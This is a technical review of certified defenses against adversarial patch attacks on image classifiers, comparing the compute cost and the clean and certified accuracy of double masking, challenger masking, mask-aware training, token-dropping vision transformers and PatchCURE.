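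Write C(n, j) for the number of ways to choose j masks out of n. If the defender never runs the same combination twice, the numbers of passes are

classifying an undisputed image: C(n, 1) + … + C(n, K)

certifying an image: C(n, 1) + … + C(n, 2K).

For K = 1, these reduce to n and n(n + 1)/2. With 36 masks and two patches, classifying an undisputed image already takes 666 passes, as many as certifying it against one patch. Certifying it against two patches takes 66,711. With three patches, classification takes 7,806 passes and certification about 2.4 million. For a fixed K, the number of passes needed for certification grows roughly with n to the power 2K.

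In their two-patch experiment, Xiang and colleagues reduced the grid to 25 masks and tested only 500 images per dataset, but they still estimate 100 hours of computing for each dataset. The script forms all 25 × 25 = 625 ordered pairs of masks, treats each pair as a single mask and then checks every pair of these, which takes 625 × 626 / 2 = 195,625 passes per image. Only 25 + 300 + 2,300 + 12,650 = 15,275 of the masked images are different. Without the repeats, the same experiment would take about eight hours.

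Certified accuracy is also much lower against two patches than against one patch of the same total area. On the 500 ImageNet images, it was 63.2% against one patch of 2% and 45.8% against two square patches of 1% each, a drop of 17.4 points. The drop was 6.4 points on ImageNette (from 95.6% to 89.2%) and 14.6 points on CIFAR-10 (from 91.2% to 76.6%).

The number of masks on the image at once explains these losses better than mask size does. The 25 masks in the two-patch test are 63 pixels wide, and the default masks for one 2% patch are 64 pixels wide. But the two-patch test applies four separate masks at once, which hide up to 32% of the image, while the one-patch test applies two, which hide up to 16%. The classifier has to label the image correctly under every arrangement.

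Zhou and colleagues point out that masking for two patches strengthens the guarantee for the clean original image but does not certify an input that already contains a patch, as inputs may after deployment. A certificate for such an input would have to cover every further patch an attacker could add, and the resulting images can differ from the clean original in two places. Treating the patched input as a new starting point requires protection against yet more patches, so the problem repeats.

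### The 2022 benchmark

PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, using ViT-B/16 and 36 masks. Its certified accuracy was higher than the clean accuracy of any earlier defense in the comparison. The highest of those was 54.6%, from PatchGuard with BagNet-17.

Certified accuracy depends heavily on the underlying network. A ResNet reached 81.6% clean and 53.0% certified accuracy. ResMLP, which mixes information between image squares without attention, reached 79.4% and 53.8%. Xiang and colleagues attribute the vision transformer's advantage to its greater tolerance of hidden pixels, which other research had already found. On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, the vision transformer reached 98.7% clean and 89.1% certified accuracy, 12.7 and 29.1 points above BagCert.

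Certified accuracy varied widely between classes. It was 100% for hamsters and African hunting dogs, but only 4% for screens and for the Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed. It was generally higher when the object filled more of the picture, since a patch or mask can hide a small object completely.

Attacks roughly indicate how much the certificate underestimates the defense's robustness. Xiang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, 63.6% of which had a certificate. An attack with 100 optimisation steps at one random location left PatchCleanser with an accuracy of 77.2%. With 200 steps and ten locations, accuracy fell to 69.9%, while the undefended network got every image wrong. Accuracy under the worst possible attack therefore lies between 63.6% and 69.9%. It is perhaps close to the lower end, because the researchers optimised the patches against the undefended network.

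## Fewer passes under the same guarantee: smaller mask sets, challenger masking and training (2022–2026)

The double-masking proof holds for any classifier and any covering mask set. A defender can therefore use fewer masks, settle disagreements differently, skip predictions that cannot affect the result, or retrain the classifier, and every certificate remains valid. These changes can still alter how many images get a certificate and how many clean images the defense classifies correctly.

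### Fewer, larger masks

An undisputed image takes n forward passes, so the most direct way to save passes is to reduce n. Xiang and colleagues tested grids from 2 by 2 to 6 by 6 masks with ViT-B/16, a patch covering 2% of the image, and 5,000 randomly selected ImageNet images. They timed the defense one image at a time on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti.

With 36 masks, an image took 672.4 milliseconds, clean accuracy was 83.8% and certified accuracy was 62.2%. With 4 masks, the figures were 78.8 milliseconds, 82.7% and 44.3%. The smaller set is 8.5 times as fast and lowers clean accuracy by only 1.1 points, but it lowers certified accuracy by 17.9 points. As the number of masks grows, certified accuracy rises steeply at first and then levels off, while the running time keeps increasing.

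Certified accuracy falls more because a certificate depends on the worst pair of masks. With four masks, two in opposite corners hide 63% of the image. Each mask is 128 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, so every masked image is missing the central 32 by 32 pixels. The grid cannot shrink much further, because although two masks that each cover 57% of the image could hide every possible patch, together they would hide the whole image and make a certificate impossible.

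Even the four-mask version is far more accurate than the single-pass defenses. On the same hardware, PatchGuard with BagNet-17 took 44.2 milliseconds per ImageNet image, a little over half as long, but its certified accuracy was only 26.0%.

Nine masks are a reasonable compromise. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, ran PatchCleanser with their own trained copy of ViT-B/16 against the same 2% patch. Reducing the number of masks from 36 to 9 lowered certified accuracy from 61.2% to 55.2% and clean accuracy from 83.2% to 82.5%. It also cut the passes for an undisputed image by a factor of four and the passes for a certificate from 666 to 45.

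### Challenger masking

The smaller grids leave the second round as it was, with a worst case that grows with the square of n. In an appendix to the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues describe a different second round, challenger masking, whose worst case is linear. It works by elimination:

1. Classify the image under each of the n masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, pick one mask at random as the candidate.
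3. Pick a challenger at random from the remaining masks whose labels differ from the candidate's. Classify the image with both masks in place.
4. If the result is the challenger's label, remove the candidate and make the challenger the new candidate. If it is anything else, including a third label, remove the challenger.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all the remaining masks have the same label, and return that label.

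Two-mask correctness guarantees the right answer here too. As before, let m\* be a mask that hides the whole patch and y the correct label, so m\* gives y both alone and combined with any other mask. When the defense compares m\* with a mask that has a different label, the combined prediction is y, so the defense removes the other mask, whether m\* is the candidate or the challenger. The defense therefore never removes m\*, and when only one label remains, that label is y.

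Each comparison takes one forward pass and removes one mask. After n − 1 comparisons only one mask is left, so the total is at most

n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1,

or 71 passes for 36 masks. Double masking can take 1,296 in the worst case, or 666 if it stores its predictions.

Challenger masking has a large advantage over double masking only when many masks disagree, as they might if an attacker were trying to slow the system down. In the example of the patched dog, 34 masks give "cat", one gives "fox" and one gives "dog". To return "dog", challenger masking has to remove the other 35 masks, which takes exactly 71 passes. Double masking takes 72 if it happens to test the "dog" mask first.

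On clean images with ViT-B/16, the second round adds only about four passes on average to the first round's 36, so cutting second-round passes saves little.

Double masking and challenger masking have the same certified accuracy because both rely on two-mask correctness, which researchers must still establish by checking all 666 masked images. Challenger masking has lower clean accuracy because it accepts stray labels more easily. Under double masking, a stray label has to survive all n second masks. Under challenger masking, several masks that give the stray label can together eliminate the masks that give the correct one. Suppose two masks on a clean photograph of a cat both give "fox". The first keeps that label when combined with one half of the "cat" masks, and the second keeps it with the other half. Double masking rejects both and returns "cat". In challenger masking, the first mask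 may eliminate its half before it loses, the second can then eliminate the rest, and the defense returns "fox".

Whether this happens depends on the random order of the comparisons, so an image without a certificate can get different labels on different runs. Xiang and colleagues confirmed on ImageNet that challenger masking is faster than double masking but less accurate on clean images. They put accuracy first and kept double masking as the main method. In the Princeton INSPIRE Research Group's released code, the line that runs challenger masking is commented out.

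Challenger masking shows that recovery from a patch does not require the O(n²) passes that Lyu and colleagues attribute to PatchCleanser.

### Skipping, storing and parallelising predictions

Other savings follow from the logic of double masking and leave every returned label unchanged.

The defense can drop a disagreeing mask at its first mismatch in the second round, as the released code does. This reduces the total work by an amount that depends on the order of the masks. When a disagreeing mask leaves the patch visible, its wrong label may persist until the defense adds a second mask that hides the patch. An attacker who knows the order can delay the mismatch by placing the patch in the corner that only the last mask covers. The mask that hides the patch still needs the full second round, because it has to pass every test.

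The defense can also avoid classifying the same masked image twice. A disagreeing mask combined with itself gives the first-round image again, and two disagreeing masks share one combined image. With d disagreeing masks, the maximum falls from n + dn to

n + d(n − 1) − d(d − 1)/2.

For 36 masks and two disagreements, this is 105 passes instead of 108. The saving grows with the number of disagreements.

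For certification, the same symmetry saves almost half the work on every image. The stored predictions also include the single-mask predictions researchers need to test the Minority Reports defense. Saxena and colleagues likewise use one set of predictions to classify and certify each traffic sign. However, stored predictions cannot be reused for the next camera image, a different network or a different mask size.

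Stopping certification at the first wrong label saves passes only on images that fail, so it saves less as certified accuracy rises. PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of ImageNet images, and at least that share still needs all 666 passes, so the saving cannot exceed 38%. With a normally trained ResNet-50 on traffic signs, only 4.8% of images are certified, so the saving could reach 95%. Stopping early also skips predictions, some of which researchers may still have to run to compute clean accuracy.

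Running masks in parallel makes the defense faster without reducing the number of forward passes. The 36 first-round predictions don't depend on one another, so a defender with eight graphics cards could give each card four or five masks. At 16.7 milliseconds per pass, the first round would ideally take about 84 milliseconds instead of 601. Xiang and colleagues used a machine with eight cards but timed the defense on one. The second round can't start until the first finishes, unless the defender runs combinations that usually turn out to be unnecessary.

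For video, Xiang and colleagues suggest defending only some of the frames. This reduces the total computation, but the guarantee then covers only those frames.

Computing time does not reliably indicate the number of forward passes. Zhou and colleagues certified the whole ImageNet validation set in 34 hours on one RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with the 38 to 40 hours they cite for PatchCleanser, even though their certificates require checks with three or four masks at once and PatchCleanser's require two. They also used a different network and different code. They leave further acceleration to future work.

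### Training on masked images

A single wrong prediction among the 666 prevents an image from being certified, so a classifier that is more accurate on masked images certifies more images with the same masks and procedure. PatchCleanser already trains its classifier on masked images with a simple method called Cutout. Xiang and colleagues blank out two squares of 128 by 128 pixels at random positions in each training image, which needs no extra forward passes.

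On ImageNet, Cutout raised certified accuracy from 59.4% to 62.1% with the vision transformer and from 41.6% to 53.0% with a ResNet. The effect was much larger on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, where a mask can easily hide what distinguishes one digit from another. The ResNet's certified accuracy there rose from 0.9% to 65.3%, and its clean accuracy from 96.6% to 96.9%.

Saha and colleagues noticed that networks trained with Cutout still misclassified some masked images in which enough of the object was visible to identify it, so they decided to train on the most harmful masks instead of random ones. Ideally, they would use the pair of masks with the highest loss for each training image, where loss rises as the network's confidence in the correct label falls. Trying all ordered pairs of 36 masks would take 1,296 forward passes per image, or 666 without duplicates.

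Their method, Greedy Cutout, picks two masks one at a time. It tries each of the n masks alone and keeps the one with the highest loss. With that mask in place, it tries each of the other n − 1 and again keeps the one with the highest loss. The network then trains on the image with both masks. The search takes 2n − 1 passes, or 17 for 9 masks and 71 for 36. It can miss the worst pair, because two masks that each raise the loss only slightly may raise it a lot together.

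A second version reduces the 71 passes to 26 by combining two mask sizes. For a patch covering 3% of the image, the 9-mask grid uses masks 100 pixels wide and the 36-mask grid uses masks 69 pixels wide. The grids line up so that each large mask covers exactly the same area as four overlapping small ones. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Try the 9 large masks and keep the worst.
2. Try the 4 small masks that make up this large mask and keep the worst.
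3. With that small mask in place, try the 9 large masks again and keep the worst.
4. Try the 4 small masks that make up this second large mask and keep the worst.

This produces two training images, one covered by the two large masks and one by the two small ones. The table shows the 26-pass version's results on ImageNet against a 3% patch.

| Network | Training | Masks | Passes to certify | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
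|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Cutout | 36 | 666 | 83.1% | 58.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Greedy Cutout | 36 | 666 | 82.0% | 62.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | Cutout | 9 | 45 | 82.4% | 52.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Greedy Cutout | 9 | 45 | 81.1% | 57.7% |
| ResNet | Cutout | 36 | 666 | 81.1% | 50.9% |
| ResNet | Greedy Cutout | 36 | 666 | 80.8% | 56.6% |
| ResNet | Cutout | 9 | 45 | 80.8% | 45.8% |
| ResNet | Greedy Cutout | 9 | 45 | 80.1% | 51.2% |

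Saha and colleagues present these results as gains in accuracy, but a defender can also use them to save passes. With Greedy Cutout and 9 masks, the vision transformer certifies almost as many images as it does with ordinary Cutout and 36 masks (57.7% against 58.1%). The ResNet certifies slightly more with the 9-mask setup than with the 36-mask one. An undisputed image then takes 9 passes instead of 36, but clean accuracy falls by 2.0 points for the transformer and 1.0 for the ResNet. The trade-off is worse for smaller patches. Against a 1% patch, the transformer certifies 59.5% of images with Greedy Cutout and 9 masks, compared with 65.2% with Cutout and 36.

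The search adds forward passes to training. Saha and colleagues trained for 10 epochs, or full runs through the training set, and ImageNet has 1.3 million training images. At 26 forward passes per image, the search adds about 338 million, roughly ten times as many as certifying the 50,000 validation images with 36 masks. If the defender then drops from 36 masks to 9, each undisputed image saves 27 passes, so it takes about 12.5 million such images to save as many passes as the search added.

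Comparisons with other ways of choosing the training masks suggest that the search is worth the computation. With the ResNet, 9 masks and a 3% patch on ImageNet, the 26-pass search gave 51.2% certified accuracy. Training on random pairs from the defense's own mask sets gave 45.1%, slightly less than ordinary Cutout, and placing the masks over the regions that mattered most to the network's prediction gave 46.9%. An exhaustive search of all 45 pairs gave 51.6%, but finding the exact worst pair is not always better. With the vision transformer and 36 masks on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, training on the worst of all 666 combinations gave 70.2%, compared with 74.5% for the 26-pass search.

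Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning designed for masks might also improve their 2026 defense, but they did not try it.

### Mask-aware training on traffic signs

Training also made a large difference on traffic signs, where PatchCleanser certified almost nothing with normally trained networks. Saxena and colleagues traced the failures to masks over the middle of the sign. With their smaller network, the error rate was about 3% under a single mask near the border, but 50% to 59% under each of the four central masks.

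Their remedy, mask-aware training, hides part of every training image with two masks from the defense's own set of 36. They draw the first mask uniformly from the set. They draw the second from the 16 masks in the central 4 by 4 block half the time, and from the whole set otherwise. The network must therefore learn to use what remains visible around the symbol. Like Cutout, this needs no search or extra forward passes.

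| Network | Training | Clean accuracy with defense | Certified accuracy | Accuracy with defense under real patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small convolutional network | Mask-aware | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Mask-aware | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

These gains are too large to be due to chance in which 2,000 images were tested, although Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once per method. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from their choice of masks. They label the normally trained networks "original PatchCleanser", but PatchCleanser uses Cutout by default, and they did not test Cutout or Greedy Cutout on the signs. Cutout alone produced an even larger gain with the ResNet on house numbers, and on ImageNet, random pairs from the defense's own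 masks did no better than Cutout. The bias towards the centre may help with signs, but they did not test the method without that bias.

### Fewer second rounds

Training a classifier to tolerate masks should also make classification faster, even with the same number of masks. If a clean image is certified, every first-round label is correct, so the labels agree and the defense stops after n passes. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the share of clean images that skip the second round. For ResNet-50 on traffic signs, mask-aware training raised this bound from 4.8% to 60.0%.

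Nobody measured the resulting saving in these experiments. Saha and colleagues report no classification times. Saxena and colleagues report neither times nor the number of images with disagreements, and they computed all 666 predictions for every image, so their experiments could not have run faster. Xiang and colleagues timed PatchCleanser but did not compare the times with and without Cutout.

Their timings suggest that training could save only a limited share of passes on ImageNet. The second round takes an estimated 4 of about 40 passes with the vision transformer and 8 of about 44 with the ResNet, so eliminating it would save roughly 10% and 18%, far less than switching from 36 masks to 9.

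The saving could be larger on traffic signs. With the smaller network and normal training, the four central masks alone average about two wrong labels per image, and each wrong label can trigger up to 35 more passes. The saving would be smaller on attacked images, because when a patch fools the classifier, the mask that hides it usually still gives a different label.

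## Vision transformers that skip hidden tokens (2021–2023)

Using fewer masks reduces the number of forward passes but not the computation in each pass. With a vision transformer, the defender can reduce that too. The model represents each 16 by 16 pixel square of the image as a token, and when a mask completely covers a square, the defender can delete its token before the first layer. The defense still makes one pass per masked image, but each pass processes fewer tokens. The reduction in computation depends on how much of the image the mask hides.

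### The cost of a token

Attention works on any number of tokens, so the layers need no changes when tokens are deleted. The network adds each square's position to its token before the deletion, which preserves the positions of the remaining tokens.

A convolutional network cannot shorten its input as easily, because it applies small filters at every position of a rectangular grid, including the blank ones. The early layers could skip most of the blank area, where the features are the same for every image. But receptive fields widen in later layers, so more features depend on visible pixels. In ResNet-50, the final receptive fields are wider than the image, so even a narrow visible strip can influence every feature in the final feature map.

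The saving for a transformer follows from the number of multiply-adds, the operations that make up nearly all of its work. In one layer with t tokens of d numbers each:

- Four linear maps prepare the tokens for attention and process the result, at a cost of 4td².
- Attention compares every token with every other token and then mixes them, which costs 2t²d.
- A small network expands each token to 4d numbers and shrinks it back to d, which costs 8td².

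The total per layer is therefore

12td² + 2t²d.

ViT-B/16 has 12 layers with d = 768, and a full image gives 197 tokens, including the class token. One forward pass takes about 17.4 billion multiply-adds. The t² term accounts for only 4% of them, so compute is nearly proportional to the number of tokens.

| Visible part of the image | Tokens | Multiply-adds | Share of a full pass |
|---|---|---|---|
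| Everything | 197 | 17.4 billion | 100% |
| A strip touching 2 columns of squares | 29 | 2.5 billion | 14% |
| A strip touching 3 columns | 43 | 3.7 billion | 21% |
| A strip touching 4 columns | 57 | 4.9 billion | 28% |
| Everything except 16 squares | 181 | 16.0 billion | 92% |
| Everything except 32 squares | 165 | 14.5 billion | 83% |

### Strip voting with fewer tokens

Levine and Feizi's strip voting hides most of the image on every pass, so it benefits most from skipping hidden tokens. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* replaces their convolutional network with a vision transformer, a combination known as Smoothed ViT. For each strip, the defense turns the masked image into tokens, deletes those whose squares are completely hidden, and runs the network on the rest. A partly visible square keeps its token, with the hidden pixels blank.

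The guarantee still holds because no hidden pixel enters the network. A patch can change only the votes of the strips it touches, and the usual condition on the winner's lead still applies. Deleting the tokens of blank squares can change predictions slightly, since those tokens would otherwise take part in attention, but it barely affected accuracy on the strips on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

A 19-pixel strip touches two columns of squares from 14 of its 16 possible starting positions within a square, and three columns from the other two. Of the 224 strips, 196 therefore need 29 tokens and 28 need 43. Together they take as much computation as about 34 full passes. Strips 37 pixels wide touch three or four columns and together take as much as about 51 full passes. Token dropping reduces the computation for strip voting by a factor of four to seven, but strip voting still takes far more than an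 undefended network.

The measured times roughly agree with the estimates. On one A100 graphics card, a plain ViT-B took 0.95 seconds for 1,024 images. Smoothed ViT took 31.5 seconds with 19-pixel strips and 58.7 seconds with 37-pixel strips, or 33 and 62 times as long. The 62 is higher than the estimate of 51, but it is close to the 63 passes' worth of computation needed if every strip touched four columns. The 25-pixel strips took as long as the 19-pixel ones, which also suggests that the timing used strips in a single position rather than the full range of positions.

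The paper reports a larger speedup, of 5 to 22 times, because it compares smoothed transformers with smoothed ResNets of similar size. The factor of 22 comes from comparing ViT-B with a wide ResNet that takes 3.1 seconds per 1,024 images without a defense. The faster network therefore contributes a factor of about 3.3, and token dropping contributes a factor of about 6.8.

The transformer was also more accurate on strips. With 19-pixel strips and a patch covering 2% of the image, ViT-B reached 69.3% clean and 38.3% certified accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 61.4% and 28.1% for the wide ResNet. Widening the strips to 37 pixels at test time, without retraining, raised clean accuracy to 73.2% and left certified accuracy almost unchanged at 38.2%. This improvement requires about 17 more full passes per image.

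### Skipping strips as well as tokens

Smoothed ViT can also reduce the number of passes by using only every s-th strip. With s = 10, 23 strips remain, which together take about as much compute as 3.5 full passes. The paper reports a time of 3.15 seconds for 1,024 images, 3.3 times that of a plain ViT-B. Clean accuracy is 68.3%, a point lower than with all the strips, and certified accuracy is 36.9%. The paper describes this version as five times slower than an ordinary ResNet-50, which is faster than ViT-B.

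With fewer strips, each patch also touches fewer of them. The maximum is ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉, as for features with small receptive fields, but r is now the strip width and s the step between strips. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most 50 / 10 = 5 strips that are 19 pixels wide and 10 pixels apart, so the winning class must lead by more than 10 of the 23 votes. The paper's appendix prints this formula with s in place of r. This is probably a mistake, because the paper reports the same certified accuracy, 36.9%, for patches covering 1% and 2% of the image. The formula above gives five strips for both sizes, while the printed one gives four for the smaller patch and five for the larger.

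Even the corrected bound can be one too low at the edge of the image, because the paper's strips wrap around from the right edge to the left. If the last strip starts at column 220, a patch in the leftmost columns touches six strips, which start at columns 210, 220, 0, 10, 20 and 30. The lead would then have to exceed 12 votes, and the result for 3% patches suggests that 31.4% of images meet this condition. The true certified accuracy against 2% patches would lie between 31.4% and 36.9%, because only patches near that edge can touch a sixth strip. A step that divides 224 evenly, such as 8 or 14, avoids the problem.

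Skipping also makes it feasible to vote on square blocks, which protect better than strips against wide, flat patches. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 block positions. For blocks 75 pixels wide, dropping tokens made ViT-S, a smaller transformer, 4.85 times as fast. A step of 10 in both directions leaves about 500 blocks, which take roughly as much compute as 100 full passes of ViT-S, or about 60 passes of an ordinary ResNet-50. The paper states that the defense is only 2.8 times slower than ResNet-50 at this step, which is inconsistent with its other figures. On ViT-B, certified accuracy was up to 5 points lower with blocks than with strips.

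### Several strips in one call

*Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents ECViT, a defense that classifies many strips of an image in one forward pass. ECViT divides the image into adjacent strips and lets each token attend only to tokens in its own strip, so the network returns a separate vote for each strip. With 19-pixel strips, one pass handles about 12 of them. Shifting all the strips by one pixel between passes covers all 224 starting positions in 19 passes.

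The number of calls falls by a factor of 12, but the computation does not, because each call handles about as many tokens as a full image. Most of the saving comes from skipping hidden squares, as in Smoothed ViT. Chen and colleagues timed the whole process, including image preparation, for 1,024 ImageNet images. Their baseline, the same ViT-B run once per strip with all its tokens, took 136.75 seconds. The table gives accuracy for a 2% patch.

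| Strip width | Time with ECViT-B | Speedup | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 pixels | 16.63 s | 8.2 times | 73.5% | 40.7% |
| 25 pixels | 22.72 s | 6.0 times | 75.3% | 40.8% |
| 37 pixels | 40.50 s | 3.4 times | 78.6% | 41.7% |

The paper claims a speedup of 4 to 8 times when discussing 37-pixel strips, but its own timings for those strips show a speedup of 3.4 times. The most accurate version therefore has the smallest speedup.

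ECViT's higher accuracy comes largely from training. The network learns in three stages to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. It first reconstructs the whole image from about 60% of it, then 60% of the image from 30%, and finally 30% from a single strip. With 37-pixel strips and the same total training time, using all three stages instead of one raised certified accuracy from 38.8% to 41.7%.

Chen and colleagues report that ECViT gains about 10 points in certified accuracy over their own ViT-B baseline, which reached 31.9% with 37-pixel strips. That baseline is weak, since Smoothed ViT reached 38.2% with the same network size and strip width. ECViT's advantage over the best comparable defense is therefore closer to 3.5 points.

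*ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie, 2022) improves accuracy in a similar way. It starts from a masked autoencoder, a transformer already trained to reconstruct hidden squares from visible ones, and trains it on strips with the same token dropping as Smoothed ViT. With 37-pixel strips, clean accuracy was 75.8% and certified accuracy 40.4%, each about 2 points higher than Smoothed ViT's. The number of strips and tokens is the same, so the computation should be too. Xiang and colleagues report that Smoothed ViT, ECViT and ViP all need more than 10 times the computation of a plain vision transformer, although a large enough step between strips can reduce it below that.

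### Detection hides too little to save much

Detection defenses, by contrast, hide a small region on each pass and show the rest. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) adapts one such defense, Minority Reports, to vision transformers. It keeps the hidden tokens in the network but prevents the other tokens from attending to them. The prediction is the same as if the hidden tokens had been dropped, but the network still computes them, so the method saves no computation.

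A patch p pixels wide touches at most ⌈p / 16⌉ + 1 tokens along each side, so a 32-pixel patch touches at most three. PatchCensor therefore hides a 3 by 3 block of tokens and moves this mask by one token per pass. On the 14 by 14 grid, this takes 12 × 12 = 144 masked passes, plus one on the full image. The defense accepts the prediction if all 145 labels agree and raises an alarm otherwise. Moving a mask one pixel at a time would take more than 36,000 passes, so nearly all of the saving comes from moving it by whole tokens. Deleting the nine hidden tokens would reduce the computation in each masked pass by less than 5%.

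With PatchCensor, Huang and colleagues certified 67% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch without retraining the network, and 69.4% after training it with hidden squares. In their comparison, a version of Minority Reports that used a ResNet-50 and the same 144 masks certified 56.3%. With a small transformer, PatchCensor took about as long as this version, but it was slower with ViT-B/16.

Huang and colleagues ignore alarms when they compute the defense's clean accuracy, so the 81.8% they report is the accuracy of the undefended network. For a 2% patch, only 73.5% of clean images pass the agreement test without retraining, and the defense raises an alarm on the other 26.5%.

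An image can also pass the test with the wrong label. Huang and colleagues show a photograph of a mud turtle that received 69 votes for "mud turtle" and 53 for "terrapin". A patch changed the 69 correct votes to "terrapin", so all 122 predictions agreed and the defense accepted the wrong label. The prediction made with the mask that hid the patch was already wrong on the clean photograph. This does not break the detection guarantee, which covers only images whose predictions are unanimous and correct before the attack.

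Larger squares save much more computation than skipping tokens. ViT-B/32 divides the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 49 squares instead of 196 and cuts the computation per pass to about a quarter. A 32-pixel patch touches at most 2 by 2 of these squares, so 36 masks suffice. ViT-B/16 needs 144 masks, yet the 36 passes of ViT-B/32 take only about as much computation as 9 of its passes. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Huang and colleagues found similar certified accuracy for both networks, and ViT-B/32 was even faster than the ResNet-50 version of Minority Reports. The disadvantage is that mask widths increase in steps of 32 pixels instead of 16, so a 47-pixel patch requires a 96-pixel mask with ViT-B/32 but only a 64-pixel mask with ViT-B/16.

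Li and colleagues delete the hidden tokens in detection too, but this doesn't visibly change the running time when each mask hides only a few squares. For patches up to 17 pixels wide, a mask hides 4 of the 196 squares, and they list 0.92 seconds per image for both their method and an earlier version of PatchCensor. They then replace the square masks with full-height vertical bands, which reduces the number of masks from 169 to 13 and the time to 0.11 seconds, an 8.4-fold speedup. Certified accuracy falls from 77.7% to 74.5%. For 32-pixel patches, which require 12 bands instead of 144 square masks, it falls from 74.6% to 70.6%. The bands hide more squares, which makes each pass slightly faster, but the speedup comes almost entirely from using fewer masks.

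Token dropping matters more in their defense against two patches. They treat opposite edges of the image as joined, so that a single window of 10 by 10 tokens can always hide two patches, each up to 33 pixels across, however far apart they are. There are 196 possible windows, and each hides 100 of the image's 196 tokens. A pass on the remaining tokens takes a little under half the computation of a full pass, so all 196 take about as much as 95 full passes. But with half the image missing, the classifier makes many more mistakes, and certified detection drops to 33.3%.

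### What double masking could save

PatchCleanser's masks also hide little of the image. By default they are 64 pixels wide and 33 pixels apart, so most do not line up with the squares. Each mask completely hides between 9 and 16 of the 196 squares, or 11 on average. Deleting those tokens would reduce the computation in the first round of 36 passes by about 6%, the equivalent of two passes.

Aligning the masks with the squares reduces computation slightly more. Masks of the same width with left edges at columns 0, 32, 64, 96, 128 and 160 still cover every 32-pixel patch, and each hides exactly 16 squares. Skipping the hidden squares then reduces computation by about 8% per pass with one mask and at most 17% with two. Certification would still take 666 passes, which together would require about as much computation as 560 full ones. The proof of recovery holds for any classifier, including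 one that skips tokens, as long as the defender uses the same version for classification and certification. Clean and certified accuracy could change, because the network would no longer receive blank squares.

Dropping hidden tokens saves more computation as the masks get larger. In the set of nine masks, each hides up to 36 squares, which reduces the computation for a first-round pass by up to 19%. In the set of four, each mask hides 64 squares, so the four passes take as much computation as 2.7 full ones, and the ten passes for a certificate take as much as about five. But going from 36 masks to 4 already reduces the first round by a factor of nine, so the further saving from token dropping is modest by comparison.

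Token dropping therefore brings the computation for strip voting into PatchCleanser's range, but strip voting remains far less accurate. Smoothed ViT with 37-pixel strips takes the equivalent of about 51 full passes per image and reaches 73.2% clean and 38.2% certified accuracy. PatchCleanser averages about 40 passes and reaches 83.9% and 62.1%. Among the fastest versions, Smoothed ViT with every tenth strip takes the equivalent of about 3.5 passes and reaches 68.3% and 36.9%, while PatchCleanser with four masks takes the time of about five passes and reaches 82.7% and 44.3%. PatchCleanser's network was trained on additional images before ImageNet, but Xiang and colleagues found that this makes only a small difference. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models with Top-k Predictions* (2025) likewise reports that masking has outperformed voting at certifying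 a model's first-choice label.

A strip often contains too little of an image for the network to classify it. Huang and colleagues tested the fifth of ImageNet images with the smallest objects. Strip voting certified recovery for 11.0% of them, whereas PatchCensor, which hides only a small square, certified detection for 51.0%. Detection is an easier task, but a network given most of the image is also less likely to miss a small object.

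Strip voting still has two practical advantages. The votes that classify an image also certify it, so certification takes the same 34 or 51 full passes as prediction, while PatchCleanser needs 666. The defender also doesn't have to choose a patch size before deployment, because the same votes certify the image against any patch too small to change enough votes to overturn the winner's lead.

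## PatchCURE: compute features once, then mask the features (2023–2024)

Skipping hidden tokens saves little computation in double masking, because most of the image stays visible and the network reprocesses the visible part for every mask. PatchCURE avoids some of this repetition by running the network's early layers once on the unmasked image, masking the resulting features, and repeating only the later layers for each mask. Xiang and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2024.

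The early layers need small receptive fields, as in PatchGuard, while the later layers can have large ones, as in PatchCleanser. The defender chooses where to split the early layers from the later ones.

### Why masking ordinary features is unsafe

Double masking works because a mask that hides the whole patch makes the attacked image identical to the clean image under the same mask. A defense that masks features needs the remaining features to be identical too. In an ordinary vision transformer, they can differ after the first attention layer, because every token then contains information from every other token.

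In their conference slides, Xiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with nine tokens, one of which the attacker controls. After one layer of global attention, all nine can carry the attacker's influence. Masking the original position leaves eight tokens that may still carry it, so only a mask over all nine would be certain to remove it.

A certificate has to cover the worst patch, even if many patches might change the distant tokens too little to matter. Masking some features doesn't limit how much a patch can change the ones left visible.

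### Splitting the network

PatchCURE starts from an existing network with L layers, such as ViT-B with its 12 attention layers. Let k now stand for the splitting layer, which can be anything from 0 to L. The construction has three steps:

1. Split the network after layer k into an early part E and a later part G, so that the network's prediction for an image x is G(E(x)).
2. Change E so that each of its features depends on only a small area of the image.
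3. Leave G unchanged and insert double masking between the two parts.

For vision transformers, Xiang and colleagues shrink the receptive fields with local attention. They divide the 14 by 14 grid of tokens into fixed groups, and each token attends only to tokens in its own group. They test groups of 2 by 2 tokens, which cover 32 by 32 pixels of the image, and groups of 14 by 1 and 14 by 2 tokens, which form full-height vertical bands 16 and 32 pixels wide.

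Receptive fields widen with every layer of a convolutional network, but with local attention they stay the same because the groups are fixed and exchange no information. A group that covers 32 by 32 pixels after one layer still covers the same pixels after twelve. The defender can therefore split the network at any depth without enlarging the region of features that a patch can corrupt.

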